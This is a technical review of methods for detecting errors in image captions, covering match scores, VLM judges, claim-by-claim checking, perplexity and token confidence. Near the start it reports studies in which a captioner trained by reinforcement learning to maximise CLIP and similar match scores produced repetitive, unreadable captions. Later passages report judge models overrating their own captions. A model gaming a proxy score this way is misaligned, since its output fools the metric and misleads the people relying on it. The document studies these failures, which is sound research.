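Match scores are also a poor check for incoherence, as Ma, Zong and colleagues (2022) showed in *Probing Cross-modal Semantics Alignment Capability from the Textual Perspective*. They trained a captioner on COCO in the ordinary way, then used reinforcement learning to maximize its match score from one of five models, including CLIP. If that score measured caption quality, the captions should have improved.

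Training the captioner on these models' scores made its captions unreadable. For one photograph, the ordinary captioner wrote "a motorcycle parked on a dirt road next to a fence". After training on CLIP's score, its caption began "a image image of a row of motorcycles parked near a row area". Training on the score from UNITER, another of the five models, produced "a motorcycle bike motorcycle bike motorcycle bike".

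Ma and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words improbable. For a caption of $T$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\dots,w_T)^{-1/T}$$

The ordinary captions had a perplexity of 7.4 under a simple language model trained on COCO's captions, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 7.4 equally likely words. After the captioner was trained on match scores, perplexity ranged from 131 with CLIP to 505 with a model called ROSITA. Training on CLIP's score also raised the average number of nouns per caption from 3.4 to 8.7 and the average cosine from 0.278 to 0.321.

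Further tests showed why. When Ma and colleagues replaced the nouns in ordinary captions with wrong ones, the scores fell sharply. When they kept the nouns and replaced all the other words at random, the scores hardly changed. They also put the nouns into fixed templates, which turned "a man riding a horse in a field" into "a image image of a man near a horse near a field". On average, all five models scored the templates higher than the original captions, even though the templates lost details such as the man riding the horse.

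*Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with BLIP, which was not among the five models, using a score based on the cosine between BLIP's image and text vectors. The average score rose from 45.1 to 47.0, while CIDEr fell from 110.5 to 68.4. One caption changed from a dog "with a tennis ball" to a dog "with a white ball with a white ball with a white". The captions were less garbled than those in the earlier study, but still full of repetition. The researchers did not test BLIP's matching head.

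They also partly fixed the problem by retraining CLIP with the bad captions as examples to reject. This raised accuracy on their own test of flawed captions by 38.2 percentage points over the best existing score. The test used the same kinds of flaws as the training captions, so it doesn't show that the retrained model would catch others.

These are extreme cases, because nobody trains BLIP to maximise a match score. However, a program that generates twenty captions and keeps the one with the highest score also favours captions that score well, though less strongly. The results also suggest that a match score would fail to detect ordinary nonsense. "Arafed woman in a black and white outfit" has all the right nouns, so it would probably score only a little lower than the same caption with "a" in place of "arafed".

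### Asking a judge model

A judge model can answer a question about the image and the caption together, rather than only comparing their vectors. The largest test of this is *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers collected about 104,000 sentences and had people label each as correct or incorrect for its image, leaving out those that people couldn't decide on. About 93,000 came from ten captioners, and the rest were prompts for image generators, which don't always draw what the prompt describes. When the researchers rechecked 539 sentences, they agreed with 97% of the labels.

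Saito and colleagues gave the judge an image and a single sentence, and told it to "judge the correctness from 0-100 points". The judge had to give the number before explaining it. If the software couldn't read the judge's response, the sentence got 50. They calculated the AUROC separately for each captioner, so that a judge couldn't do well merely by recognising a bad captioner's style.

The table shows six of the 21 models tested. The average covers eight captioners, four of which are in the table. ShareGPT's captioner, from 2023, was the least accurate of the ten, with errors in 26.6% of its sentences.

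| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini-3-Pro's captions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (or BLIP-2) | 53.5% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 73.6% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 52.9% | 66.5% |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
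| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |

The model in the first row could be BLIP or BLIP-2, because the paper uses the first name in its table and the second in its text. The table lists 1.2 billion parameters, which fits BLIP-2 better, since BLIP's base model has about 250 million. Either way, the model scored barely better than guessing. A version of CLIP trained specifically to notice small differences in wording did no better, at 52.0%.

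GPT-5's average is a big improvement on BLIP's, but it still means that more than one pair in five was in the wrong order.

Captions from better captioners were harder to check. GPT-5 made errors in only 6.5% of its sentences, but those errors tended to be subtle. No judge scored above 62.2% on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. BLIP is an old and weak captioner, so its captions may be easier to check. Its mistakes may be more like those of ShareGPT, whose captions the best judges ranked correctly about 85% of the time.

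All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better. It is hard to say how much better, because a model's general ability only roughly predicted how well it judged captions. Two Qwen models beat Llama-4 on MMMU, a well-known test of reasoning about images, but were worse at judging captions.

### What the judges miss

Models overrated their own captions, much as BLIP's filter did when it shared parameters with the captioner. GPT-5-mini and the smaller version of Llama-4 did about equally well on ShareGPT's captions (81.5% and 80.8%), but on the smaller Llama-4's own captions, GPT-5-mini got 73.0% and Llama-4 only 59.9%. GPT-4o also gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than it gave Llama-4's.

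The two best judges fit this pattern. Gemini-3-Pro was better than GPT-5 at checking GPT-5's captions, and GPT-5 was better at checking Gemini-3-Pro's. But GPT-5 wrote only about 145 wrong sentences and Gemini-3-Pro about 190, so chance could account for some of the difference. A pipeline that has replaced BLIP with a newer VLM should still use a different model as the judge.

Judges also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description. These sentences are wrong less often, but the wrong ones got higher scores too. The judges scored each sentence by itself, so its position could not have affected the score directly. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be general summaries of a kind that is common in training data. This could be a problem for BLIP, because a typical BLIP caption, such as "a living room with a couch and a table", reads like an opening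 sentence.

A sentence's plausibility can also mislead a judge. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images and found that Llama-4 assigned higher probabilities to the wording of the wrong sentences than to that of the right ones. Llama-4 was still a fairly good judge, so it must have used the image as well.

Judges were worst at detecting errors in number and direction, such as "a person facing left" when the person faces right. CLIPScore also struggled with counts, and Kelly and colleagues found that position and counting are still the main weaknesses of the newest VLMs. If a robot needs to know how many mugs are on a table, a high score from a judge is weak evidence that the caption has the right number. Judges were also poor at marking which words in a sentence were wrong, even when told that it contained an error.

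### Combining judges, and keeping only the best captions

Averaging the scores of two judges usually helped. The smaller Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini together reached 86.0% on ShareGPT's captions, 4.5 points above the better of the two and slightly above GPT-5 alone. On GPT-4o's captions they reached 73.9%, a gain of 4.2 points. The models presumably make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But Llama-4 was a biased judge of captions it had written itself, and adding it to GPT-5-mini lowered the result on those by 0.7 points.

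Averaging several scores from the same judge can also improve its results. Saito and colleagues had the smaller Llama-4 write out its reasoning before giving a score, with enough randomness that the reasoning varied each time. Averaging ten scores raised its AUROC from 80.6% to 83.7% on ShareGPT's captions, and from 71.1% to 75.0% on GPT-4o's. Five scores gave most of the benefit. Without averaging, reasoning before scoring usually helped Llama-4 by two to four points, but the results for GPT-4.1-mini were mixed. Giving the judge the earlier sentences of the description as context didn't clearly help either model.

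A mediocre judge can still be useful to someone who needs only a few captions. Saito and colleagues kept the 20% of sentences that the smaller Llama-4 scored highest. This lowered the share of wrong sentences in GPT-4o's captions from 8.2% to 5.0%, even though Llama-4's AUROC on those captions was only 67.8%. The improvement was larger for weaker captioners such as ShareGPT's.

Keeping only a fifth of the sentences, however, discards most of the correct ones. GPT-4o wrote 12,790 of the labelled sentences, of which about 1,050 were wrong. Keeping a fifth leaves about 2,560 sentences, 130 of them wrong, and discards 10,230, about 9,310 of them right. This loss is worth accepting when selecting training data. In another experiment, CLIP learned more from a million captions that a judge had selected than from a million random ones. But the filter would discard too much for a robot that needs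 to know about every object in the room. A program that must keep most of its captions needs a different cut-off, which depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Short captions and crops

Unlike the task of checking BLIP's captions, HalDec-Bench uses whole pictures and sentences that average 17 or 18 words, taken from newer models' detailed descriptions.

Saito and colleagues also ran four of the judges on shorter captions from FOIL, which average 12 words, and HAT, which average 14. HAT is a set of about 400 captions that people labelled for *ALOHa*. According to the appendix of *HalDec-Bench*, its captions came from a captioner, which makes HAT the closest match to BLIP's output.

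| Judge | FOIL | HAT | HalDec-Bench, ShareGPT's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 89.6% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 91.8% | 76.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-4 (109B) | 90.3% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.6% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

All four judges were very good at catching swapped nouns but much less reliable on HAT, where Llama-4 did worse than on ShareGPT's longer sentences. So short captions are not always easier to check, and a checker that does well on artificial errors may do much worse on real ones. For BLIP's captions of whole photographs, an AUROC of about 75% to 85% seems a reasonable guess for judges of this generation.

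FOIL and HAT also use whole images, so there is still no comparable figure for captions of crops. But developers already use judges on crops when they clean training data. In *ROVI* (2025), a dataset of labelled objects for training image generators, the software crops each box and asks Qwen2-VL whether the crop matches its caption. To save time, the judge is limited to one token. The software gets a graded score by adding up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and other capitalisations, and doing the same for "no". It keeps the object only if the total for "yes" is well above the total for "no".

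The 7B version of Qwen2-VL may be a weak judge. It averaged only 53.2% on HalDec-Bench, about the same as BLIP. Checking a short caption of one object is probably easier, and a yes-or-no probability may work better than a score out of 100, but both assumptions need testing.

*ZoomGain* (2026) uses a stricter check that hides the proposed answer from the judges. Two models each answer an open question about an image crop ten times, and the software keeps the proposed answer only if each model agrees with it at least six times. This caught a caption that gave the number on a racing car as 3 instead of 8, and another that called a white door handle silver. Each model gave the right answer all ten times in both cases. The system also asks questions without any image and rejects answers that a model can guess from the wording alone.

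Another option is to test whether a caption picks out the right object. *PixVL* (2026) does this in two ways while training a model to describe regions. The model first has to draw the region again from the caption alone. It then has to pick the region the caption describes from a set of ten, where the other nine were chosen to be easily confused with it. The second test is useful because a vague caption can pass the first. For example, "a chair" is enough to find the only chair in a room, but it doesn't distinguish that chair from nine similar ones.

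A caption could still pass both tests with a false detail that doesn't affect the choice. If only one of the ten regions shows a red mug, "a red mug full of coffee" will identify that region even if the mug is empty. The same model writes the captions and redraws the regions, so it may accept its own mistakes, as BLIP's filter did.

Cropping also limits which errors a judge can detect. OmniParser's captioner described a three-dot menu button as a loading indicator, which was a fair description of the crop, so a judge given only that crop would probably have accepted it. To catch the error, the judge would need the whole screen, with a box around the captioned icon.

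## Does checking a caption claim by claim work better?

On long captions, splitting the text into claims and checking each one separately worked better than having a model reread and correct the whole text. Separate checks can also show which claim is wrong. If a judge gives "a red mug next to a laptop on a wooden desk" 40 points out of 100, the score doesn't show whether the mug is blue or the laptop is missing. The benefit is less certain for a short BLIP caption, because each extra check could reject a true claim.

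### One caption, eight claims

A language model first lists the claims in the caption, and the software then chooses a tool for each. The mug caption contains at least eight claims:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| There is a mug | Object detector, searching for "mug" |
| There is a laptop | Object detector, searching for "laptop" |
| There is a desk | Object detector, searching for "desk" |
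| The mug is red | Ask a VLM what colour the mug is |
| The desk is wooden | Ask a VLM what the desk is made of |
| The mug is next to the laptop | Ask a VLM, or measure the gap between the two boxes |
| The mug is on the desk | Ask a VLM |
| The laptop is on the desk | Ask a VLM |

The object detector has to accept any object name as text, because captions mention far more kinds of object than a fixed list would cover. Its boxes show roughly where objects are, but a mug's box can overlap a desk's box whether the mug is on the desk or on a shelf behind it.

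This caption contains no claims that a text reader could check. A text reader would be useful for BLIP's caption of the Nautica watch, which began with "navitta", because it could read the brand name from the picture.

After the claims are checked, a language model deletes or corrects the ones that failed. If the VLM answers that the mug is blue, the language model can delete "red" or replace it with "blue". Correction keeps more information, but it puts the VLM's answer into the caption, so a wrong answer creates a new error.

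Deleting claims that fail the check can remove true information. Suppose the caption is entirely true, but the laptop's screen hides half of the mug and the object detector misses it. The claim "there is a mug" fails, so it is deleted along with the claim about the mug's colour and both claims about its position. The caption becomes "a laptop on a wooden desk". It has lost four true claims, and a robot that later needs the mug has no record of it.

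Splitting a caption into claims can also hide incoherence. A language model would probably split "arafed woman in a black and white outfit" into "there is a woman" and "the outfit is black and white". Both claims could pass the check because neither contains the non-word "arafed".

### Deleting what an object detector cannot find

*Visual Fact Checker* (Ge, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind, VisualFactChecker. Two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Kosmos-2, each describe the image. A language model merges the descriptions and lists every object a detector could look for. An object detector searches for them, and the language model removes any object the detector didn't find from the merged description.

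On 5,000 COCO images, the check raised the average CLIP similarity between caption and image (the cosine times 100) from 32.41 to 32.90. This is weak evidence of greater accuracy. Captions written by people scored 30.36, below LLaVA-1.5's 32.08, so the score seems to depend more on detail than on accuracy. People also preferred VisualFactChecker's captions to the other captioners', but they were judging correctness, detail and fluency together. Neither result shows how many real objects the system deleted.

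For pictures of 3D models, Ge and colleagues used question answering instead of the object detector. The language model wrote up to five questions about features such as shape and colour, and LLaVA-1.5 answered them. CLIP similarity rose from 32.71 to 34.01, a larger gain than for the photographs.

Using several detectors can reduce the number of real objects deleted. The pipeline in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes an object only if three detectors all fail to find it. If each missed 10% of real objects independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. But they would tend to miss the same hidden or blurry objects, so the benefit would be smaller. The rule also leaves more invented objects in the caption. If each detector wrongly found 5% of absent objects, again independently, about 14% of invented objects would stay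 in.

An object detector may be a poor choice even for checking objects. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had people label the objects in LLaVA-NeXT's long captions as real or hallucinated. An object detector separated the two with an AUROC of only 61.5%. Asking LLaVA-NeXT "Is there a {} in the photo?", with the object's name filled in, reached 81.4%. But at a threshold that caught 95% of the hallucinations, this method would also have flagged 71.7% of the real objects.

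The result is more surprising because LLaVA-NeXT was checking its own captions. As in Sun and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5, asking about each object separately removes the preceding text that made the object seem likely. BLIP's captions have much less preceding text, so separate questions may help them less.

An object detector also misses many kinds of error. In *ZINA*, a 2026 study of error correction, annotators found that wrong objects made up only 30% of the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions. Wrong attributes made up 35%, and the rest were misread text, wrong numbers, wrong relations and misidentified people or places.

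### Asking about every claim

CapMAS, the system that Lee, Yoon and colleagues built, checks every kind of claim with questions. A language model splits the caption, and a VLM receives the image with one claim at a time, preceded by "True or False?". The suspicion score for a claim $u$ depends on the probabilities of the two answers:

$$H(u)=-\log\max\big(p(\text{True})-p(\text{False}),\,\epsilon\big)$$

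Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but that would give almost every claim the same score.) If the VLM gives "True" a probability of 0.9 and "False" 0.1, the score is 0.22, and at 0.6 and 0.4 it is 1.61. A language model then rewrites the caption without the claims that score above a threshold.

The researchers measured both what this fixed and what it lost. For factuality, GPT-4o split each caption into claims and judged them using the image and a description written by a person. For coverage, a language model tried to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image from the caption alone. The table shows the results when LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote the captions and checked them:

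| Threshold | Required lead of "True" over "False" | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 76.9 | 43.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 76.8 | 40.0 |

The loosest threshold gave most of the benefit and reduced coverage by only one point. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced coverage by another 3.7 points without improving factuality.

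The factuality scores are only useful for comparison. In a separate test of the measure, correct captions written by people scored 62.8, so a score of 72.2 doesn't mean that 28% of the claims were false.

The best evidence for checking captions claim by claim comes from GPT-4V's captions. When Lee, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4V reread and correct its whole caption, factuality fell from 77.1 to 72.3, and to 69.8 after three rounds. When CapMAS checked the original captions claim by claim with InternVL-Chat-V1.5, a weaker VLM, factuality rose to 82.1 and coverage stayed at 53.5.

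The comparison isn't entirely fair. When rereading, GPT-4V was also told to make the caption more complete, which may have led it to add new errors. It was also reviewing its own captions, which models tend to overrate. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B was checking its own captions too, and splitting them into claims still helped.

The choice of checker affected how much correct information stayed in the captions. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B as the checker, the factuality of GPT-4V's captions rose to 83.3, but coverage fell to 50.8 because the weaker model rejected details that GPT-4V had described correctly. A BLIP caption has fewer fine details to lose, but a checker that can't recognize what is in a blurred crop could also reject correct details.

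### Matching tools to claims

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UniHD, a system that chooses which tools to use for each claim, as in the mug example. GPT-4V writes a query for each tool a claim needs. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for objects, a text reader reads signs and labels, and a web search finds outside facts. GPT-4V itself answers queries about colours, positions and actions. It then uses the image and all the evidence to judge each claim.

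Chen and colleagues tested this on claims from 200 captions and 200 answers to questions about images, all written by older VLMs:

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone, no examples | 74.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4V alone, two worked examples | 80.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4V with tools | 85.3% | 22.3% |

The tools helped catch more false claims but did not reduce false alarms. Two worked examples in the prompt had helped about as much. The tools helped mostly with misread text and outside facts. They made little difference to claims about attributes, presumably because GPT-4V was only answering another question about the same picture.

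The tools also caused some errors. In one case, a tool supplied wrong evidence and GPT-4V accepted it. In another, the evidence was right but GPT-4V kept its original, wrong judgment.

### Finding and replacing the wrong words

Other methods try to identify exactly which words are wrong. CHAIR and HalCECE do this for objects, but only on images that people have annotated. *ALOHa* needs human-written captions of the same image. It matches each object in the tested caption to a similar object from those captions or from an object detector, and uses each of these reference objects only once. The object with the worst match is the most likely to be hallucinated.

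This method can allow for uncertain wording by ignoring "possibly a Frisbee" and accepting "fork or knife" if either is there. But it can miss an error when the wrong object resembles the right one. For example, it matched a hallucinated electric guitar to the acoustic guitar in people's captions.

In captions known to contain a hallucination, the object *ALOHa* rated most likely to be hallucinated was in fact hallucinated 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. *ALOHa* still failed on about four in five of these captions. The test also includes wrong verbs and relations, which *ALOHa* is not designed to find because it only compares objects.

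In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) trained a system to correct wrong words as well as detect them. In their main example, a caption describes a delivery truck with its doors open, "revealing several books". The system should mark only "books", label it as an object error, and replace it with "containers and boxes".

ZINA checks a caption in two steps. First, a VLM lists the suspect words and the type of each error, and ordinary code marks those words in the caption. A second VLM then decides whether each marked word is wrong and suggests a replacement. The models never have to copy out the rest of the caption, so they can't change it by accident. When GPT-4o copied out a caption in one test, it changed "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine".

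To provide data for training and testing ZINA, 211 people marked the errors in about 6,900 descriptions by twelve captioners, including BLIP-2. ZINA's F1 score for finding the wrong words and naming the type of error was 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. According to the supplement to *ZINA*, a two-step version of GPT-4o scored 31.8, and an untrained two-step version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model ZINA is built on, scored 35.2. So both the training and the two steps seem to have helped.

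However, all of these systems also received a detailed description of the image written by a person, averaging 144 words. A robot has no such description of the crop it has just captioned. GPT-4o scored 27.0 without the image, only 2.4 points lower than with it, so it was mostly comparing the caption with the description. ZINA would probably do worse without the description, and it tended to miss errors even with it.

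ZINA's lead was smaller on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where its average F1 score across true and false claims was 83.1, compared with 81.6 for UniHD. The scores were higher mostly because the task was easier, since the software only had to classify ready-made claims as true or false.

### When the checker is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the checker makes mistakes too. *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much damage these mistakes can do. The paper's system, ChatCaptioner, was meant to make captions more detailed. BLIP-2 described the image, ChatGPT asked nine further questions about it, and BLIP-2 answered them. ChatGPT, which never received the image, then summarised the conversation as a new caption.

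ChatGPT's questions raised the share of annotated objects that appeared in the captions from 33% to 51% on 200 images. But people judged only about 67% of BLIP-2's answers correct, and 19% of the final captions were wrong. They traced 94% of those wrong captions to BLIP-2's answers rather than ChatGPT's questions or summaries, so replacing ChatGPT with a better language model would not have helped much.

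Zhu and colleagues also told BLIP-2 to "say you don't know honestly" if it was unsure. It expressed uncertainty about 147 of 1,800 questions. People found that 88 of these couldn't be answered from the image, such as the age of someone when the picture showed only their hands. BLIP-2 would have got another 30 wrong. The instruction prevented 118 bad answers but also 29 good ones.

Instructing BLIP-2 to express uncertainty reduced the number of wrong answers by about 15%, but 674 remained. Its expressions of uncertainty were usually justified but too rare to make the answers reliable.

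Checking a claim is easier than answering an open question. ChatGPT had instructions to avoid yes-or-no questions, so BLIP-2 had to supply the colour or expression itself. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead tested how well models could judge whether 1,380 separate claims were true of an image. The larger of two BLIP-2 models was right 82.8% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5, the best model tested, was right 85.1% of the time.

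Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a checker that accepted every fact could be right about 80% of the time without catching any errors. The facts came from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 labeled more than 80% of the facts in similar answers from the same models as true.

Still, an average over many facts can rank captioners fairly well even if the verdicts on individual facts are too unreliable for a robot to act on. FaithScore, the share of an answer's facts that the checker accepts, had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of the answers' accuracy, compared with 0.20 for CLIPScore and 0.17 for CHAIR.

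Current models are much better than BLIP-2 at answering questions. The best ones got 96% to 98% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right, compared with 67% for BLIP-2 in ChatCaptioner. The questions were different and some had no image, so the gap isn't an exact measure of progress. Current models are still weak on position, so they are less reliable for checking "the mug is next to the laptop" than "there is a mug".

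Small error rates also add up when a caption contains several claims. If errors are independent, a checker that is 85% accurate on each claim has a 27% chance of getting all eight verdicts about the mug right, and one that is 97% accurate has a 78% chance.

If most captions are right, most of these mistakes will be false alarms. In captions from BLIP-large and BLIP-2, about one object in 40 was hallucinated for ordinary photographs and one in 10 for generated pictures. If UniHD's error rates applied to 1,000 such claims and one in 10 was false, it would catch 85 of the 100 false claims and flag 200 true ones. If one in 40 was false, it would catch 21 of 25 and flag about 217 true ones, so deleting every flagged claim would remove about ten true claims for each false one.

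Those rates come from GPT-4V, and a current model should do better. But automatic deletion still makes sense only if the checker is considerably more accurate than the captioner. BLIP-2 may well be too inaccurate to check its own captions this way.

### What the extra checks cost

Judging the mug caption as a whole takes one call to a VLM, which can return a single number. CapMAS would need about ten calls: one to split the caption, eight to check the claims and one to rewrite it. For a robot's map with 500 objects and ten captioned crops of each, that would be 50,000 calls instead of 5,000.

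Each of CapMAS's checks produces only one word, and the checks can run at the same time. Lee, Yoon and colleagues say that rewriting the caption takes most of the computation, and that the total is comparable to having one model review and rewrite the whole text. However, their captions were far longer than BLIP's. For a ten-word caption, processing the image again for each claim could easily take more computation than the rewriting, unless the software saves and reuses the encoded image.

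In early 2023, ChatCaptioner's ten rounds of questions cost about half a cent per image in ChatGPT fees, not counting the computing needed to run BLIP-2. Time can be a bigger problem. UniHD has to wait for its tools to run, and according to the ZINA paper, ZINA's two steps may be too slow for real-time use.

Two changes can reduce the computation. The first is to send all the claims in a single request, as Chen and colleagues did. The VLM then processes the image only once, but it sees the other claims while judging each one, which loses some of the isolation that helped LLaVA-NeXT. The second is to skip rewriting the caption. A robot's map doesn't need a fluent sentence, so the software can store "mug" and "on desk" as separate entries and leave out "red" if that claim fails.

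The same money could also buy more judgements of the whole caption. In *HalDec-Bench*, averaging ten scores from one judge raised its AUROC by three to four points. If the software discards the whole caption after any error, averaging may be a better use of ten calls than checking separate claims. Splitting the caption into claims makes more sense when part of it is worth keeping, such as the position of a mug whose colour is wrong.

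## Do the wording and the captioner's own signals give errors away?

Asking a second model about every crop takes time and money, so it makes sense to try faster, cheaper checks first. Software can look for nonsense in the caption's wording and save the probabilities and other numbers the captioner computed while writing it. Checks on the wording catch many incoherent captions, but they can't tell whether a fluent caption is true. The captioner's word probabilities expose some of the false ones. Signals from deeper inside the model score higher in published tests, but those tests mostly use long descriptions, where a word's position alone predicts errors almost as well.

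### Checks on the text alone

Repetition is the easiest fault to measure. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, use the share of word sequences that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{RE-}n=\frac{\sum_{g}\max(0,\,c(g)-1)}{\sum_{g}c(g)}$$

where $g$ is a sequence of $n$ words and $c(g)$ is the number of times it occurs in the caption. BLIP's "the qaoo loading logo is shown above the qaoo loading logo" contains ten two-word sequences, three of which are repeats, so its RE-2 is 0.3. An ordinary caption can also score above zero. "A red mug next to a red book" repeats "a red" and gets 0.14. And "nautica men's men's chronograph" gets 0, because no pair of words occurs twice, so the software should also look for the same word twice in a row.

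Severe repetition is easy to spot. Zohrabi and colleagues tested a method that changes a VLM's attention during generation to reduce hallucination, and some of the descriptions became incoherent. One description of a pan of food kept repeating "rice and rice pilaf with". About 93% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 2% when the model described the same picture without the change.

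Checking captions against a dictionary catches "arafed", "qaoo" and "totemologist", but it also flags brand names, whether correct, like "Nautica", or misread, like BLIP's "navitta". For "arafed" and its variants, a short list of known spellings is safer. Software may even be able to repair these captions, since the word usually stands where "a" or "an" should be.

Checking captions against a word list won't catch web boilerplate such as "for sale" or "coloring pages", because every word is real. Detecting it requires patterns. A pattern for street addresses, for example, would catch the address that BLIP-2 invented for an aerial photograph. But such patterns can also reject true captions of photographs that show a "for sale" sign or a house number.

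Perplexity, which Ma and colleagues used on captions from a model trained to raise a match score, can flag faults that nobody listed in advance. It is calculated from the word probabilities of a language model that never receives the image. Suppose the language model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.02 and "couch" 0.1. The product is 0.001, so the perplexity of the three words is $0.001^{-1/3}=10$. If "arafed" replaces "a" with a probability of 0.0000005 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 1,000.

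The effect is smaller in longer captions. In a ten-word caption that would otherwise have a perplexity of 10, the same substitution raises it only to about 40. Checking the least likely word as well as the overall score would help.

Perplexity also depends on the language model's training data. A model trained on web text, which includes millions of adverts, may give "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale" a low perplexity. One trained on COCO captions would flag the advert, but probably also an accurate caption with unusual words. Perplexity can miss loops as well. Beam search looks for probable text, and Holtzman and colleagues found that it led GPT-2 into loops, so language models must assign some loops a high probability. A separate repetition check is therefore worth keeping.

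Perplexity doesn't measure whether a caption is true. In the example above, "a grey couch" has a perplexity of 10 whatever colour the couch is. If "red" is a slightly more common word for couches, with a probability of 0.03, "a red couch" has a lower perplexity of 8.7, even if the couch is grey. Hallucinations often come from such expectations about which word is likely. The invented fork in Rohrbach and colleagues' example was the word their language model ranked most likely for that position, and Saito and colleagues found that false sentences can be more likely as text than true ones. Rejecting captions with high perplexity could therefore remove unusual but accurate captions and keep hallucinated ones.

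### How sure the captioner was of each word

The captioner's own probabilities do depend on the image. Two simple scores use them. The first is the negative log likelihood of the word that the captioner wrote, and the second is the entropy of its whole distribution at that point:

$$\text{NLL}_t=-\ln p_t(w_t), \qquad H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, given the image and the earlier words. High values suggest doubt.

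After writing "a", the decoder might assign probabilities of 0.35 to "red", 0.30 to "grey", 0.20 to "brown", 0.10 to "leather" and 0.05 to one other word. The NLL is 1.05 if it then writes "red" and 1.20 if it writes "grey", but the entropy is about 1.43 either way. If the decoder had assigned 0.97 to one colour and 0.03 to another, the entropy would be only 0.13.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) gives a good reason to expect these scores to help. When a model samples words at random, its chance of hallucinating at each step equals the total probability it puts on unsupported words. If the couch in the first case above is grey, that total is 0.55, from "red" and "brown". Software can't calculate this total without knowing the couch's colour, so it uses entropy as a substitute.

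Entropy fails as a substitute when the captioner is confidently wrong. If the 0.97 is on "red", the chance of a hallucination is 97% and the entropy is still 0.13. Entropy can also be high just because two words fit the same object. A captioner that splits its probability evenly between "couch" and "sofa" has an entropy of 0.69 at that word. According to *HalLoc* (2025), token probabilities often track real error rates poorly because they aren't calibrated.

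Averaging word probabilities over a sentence, as the baselines in *VIB-Probe* (2026) do, can also hide a single invented word. Suppose a nine-word caption has eight words with probability 0.9 and an invented "fork" at 0.2, while a plainer, correct caption has nine words at 0.75. The first has the higher average (0.82 against 0.75) and the higher product (0.086 against 0.075), so beam search would rank it higher. Only the minimum (0.2 against 0.75) favors the correct caption. This may partly explain why *Seeing is Believing* (2024) found that length-adjusted sentence likelihood was a poor predictor of hallucination for three VLMs on COCO images.

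### Confidence in the words that matter

Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, got better results by choosing which words to score. They used OFA fine-tuned on COCO captions, so it writes short captions much like BLIP's. The basic version of their method, TLC-A, gives the captioner an image and a caption, which another model or a person may have written, and records the probability the captioner assigns to each token. It then takes the average or minimum of these probabilities over the whole caption or over selected words.

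The first test used Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles, each with two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. In one puzzle, the first caption describes a mug in some grass and the second describes grass in a mug. For the image score, a model has to match each caption to its own image. OFA's image-text matching score was correct on 10.25% of the puzzles, and the average token probability was correct on 27.00%.

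That is a big improvement on a bad baseline, but it is only eight puzzles more than guessing, which gets 25%. People got 88.5%. The text score, for which the model has to match each image to its own caption, fell slightly, from 30.75% to 29.25%.

The difference between the two scores probably comes from wording. Any preference for common phrases cancels out when one caption is tested against two images, because the wording is the same both times, but not when two captions are tested against one image. It may also have cancelled out in a second test, on about 6,500 examples, where the model had to pick the image that fitted a caption's verb, such as a person swimming rather than walking. Choosing by the verb's probability was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the matching score. A robot with one crop and one caption has no second image to compare, so neither result is strong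 evidence of how well the method would work for it.

The COCO experiment is closer to real use. OFA produced 25 candidate captions for each image by beam search. The software checked them in order, starting with the most probable, and rejected a caption if the captioner's confidence in any word for one of COCO's 80 object categories was too low. It kept the first caption that passed, or the original if none did. Petryk and colleagues used other images to choose the cut-off, so that at least 99% of the accepted objects were really there.

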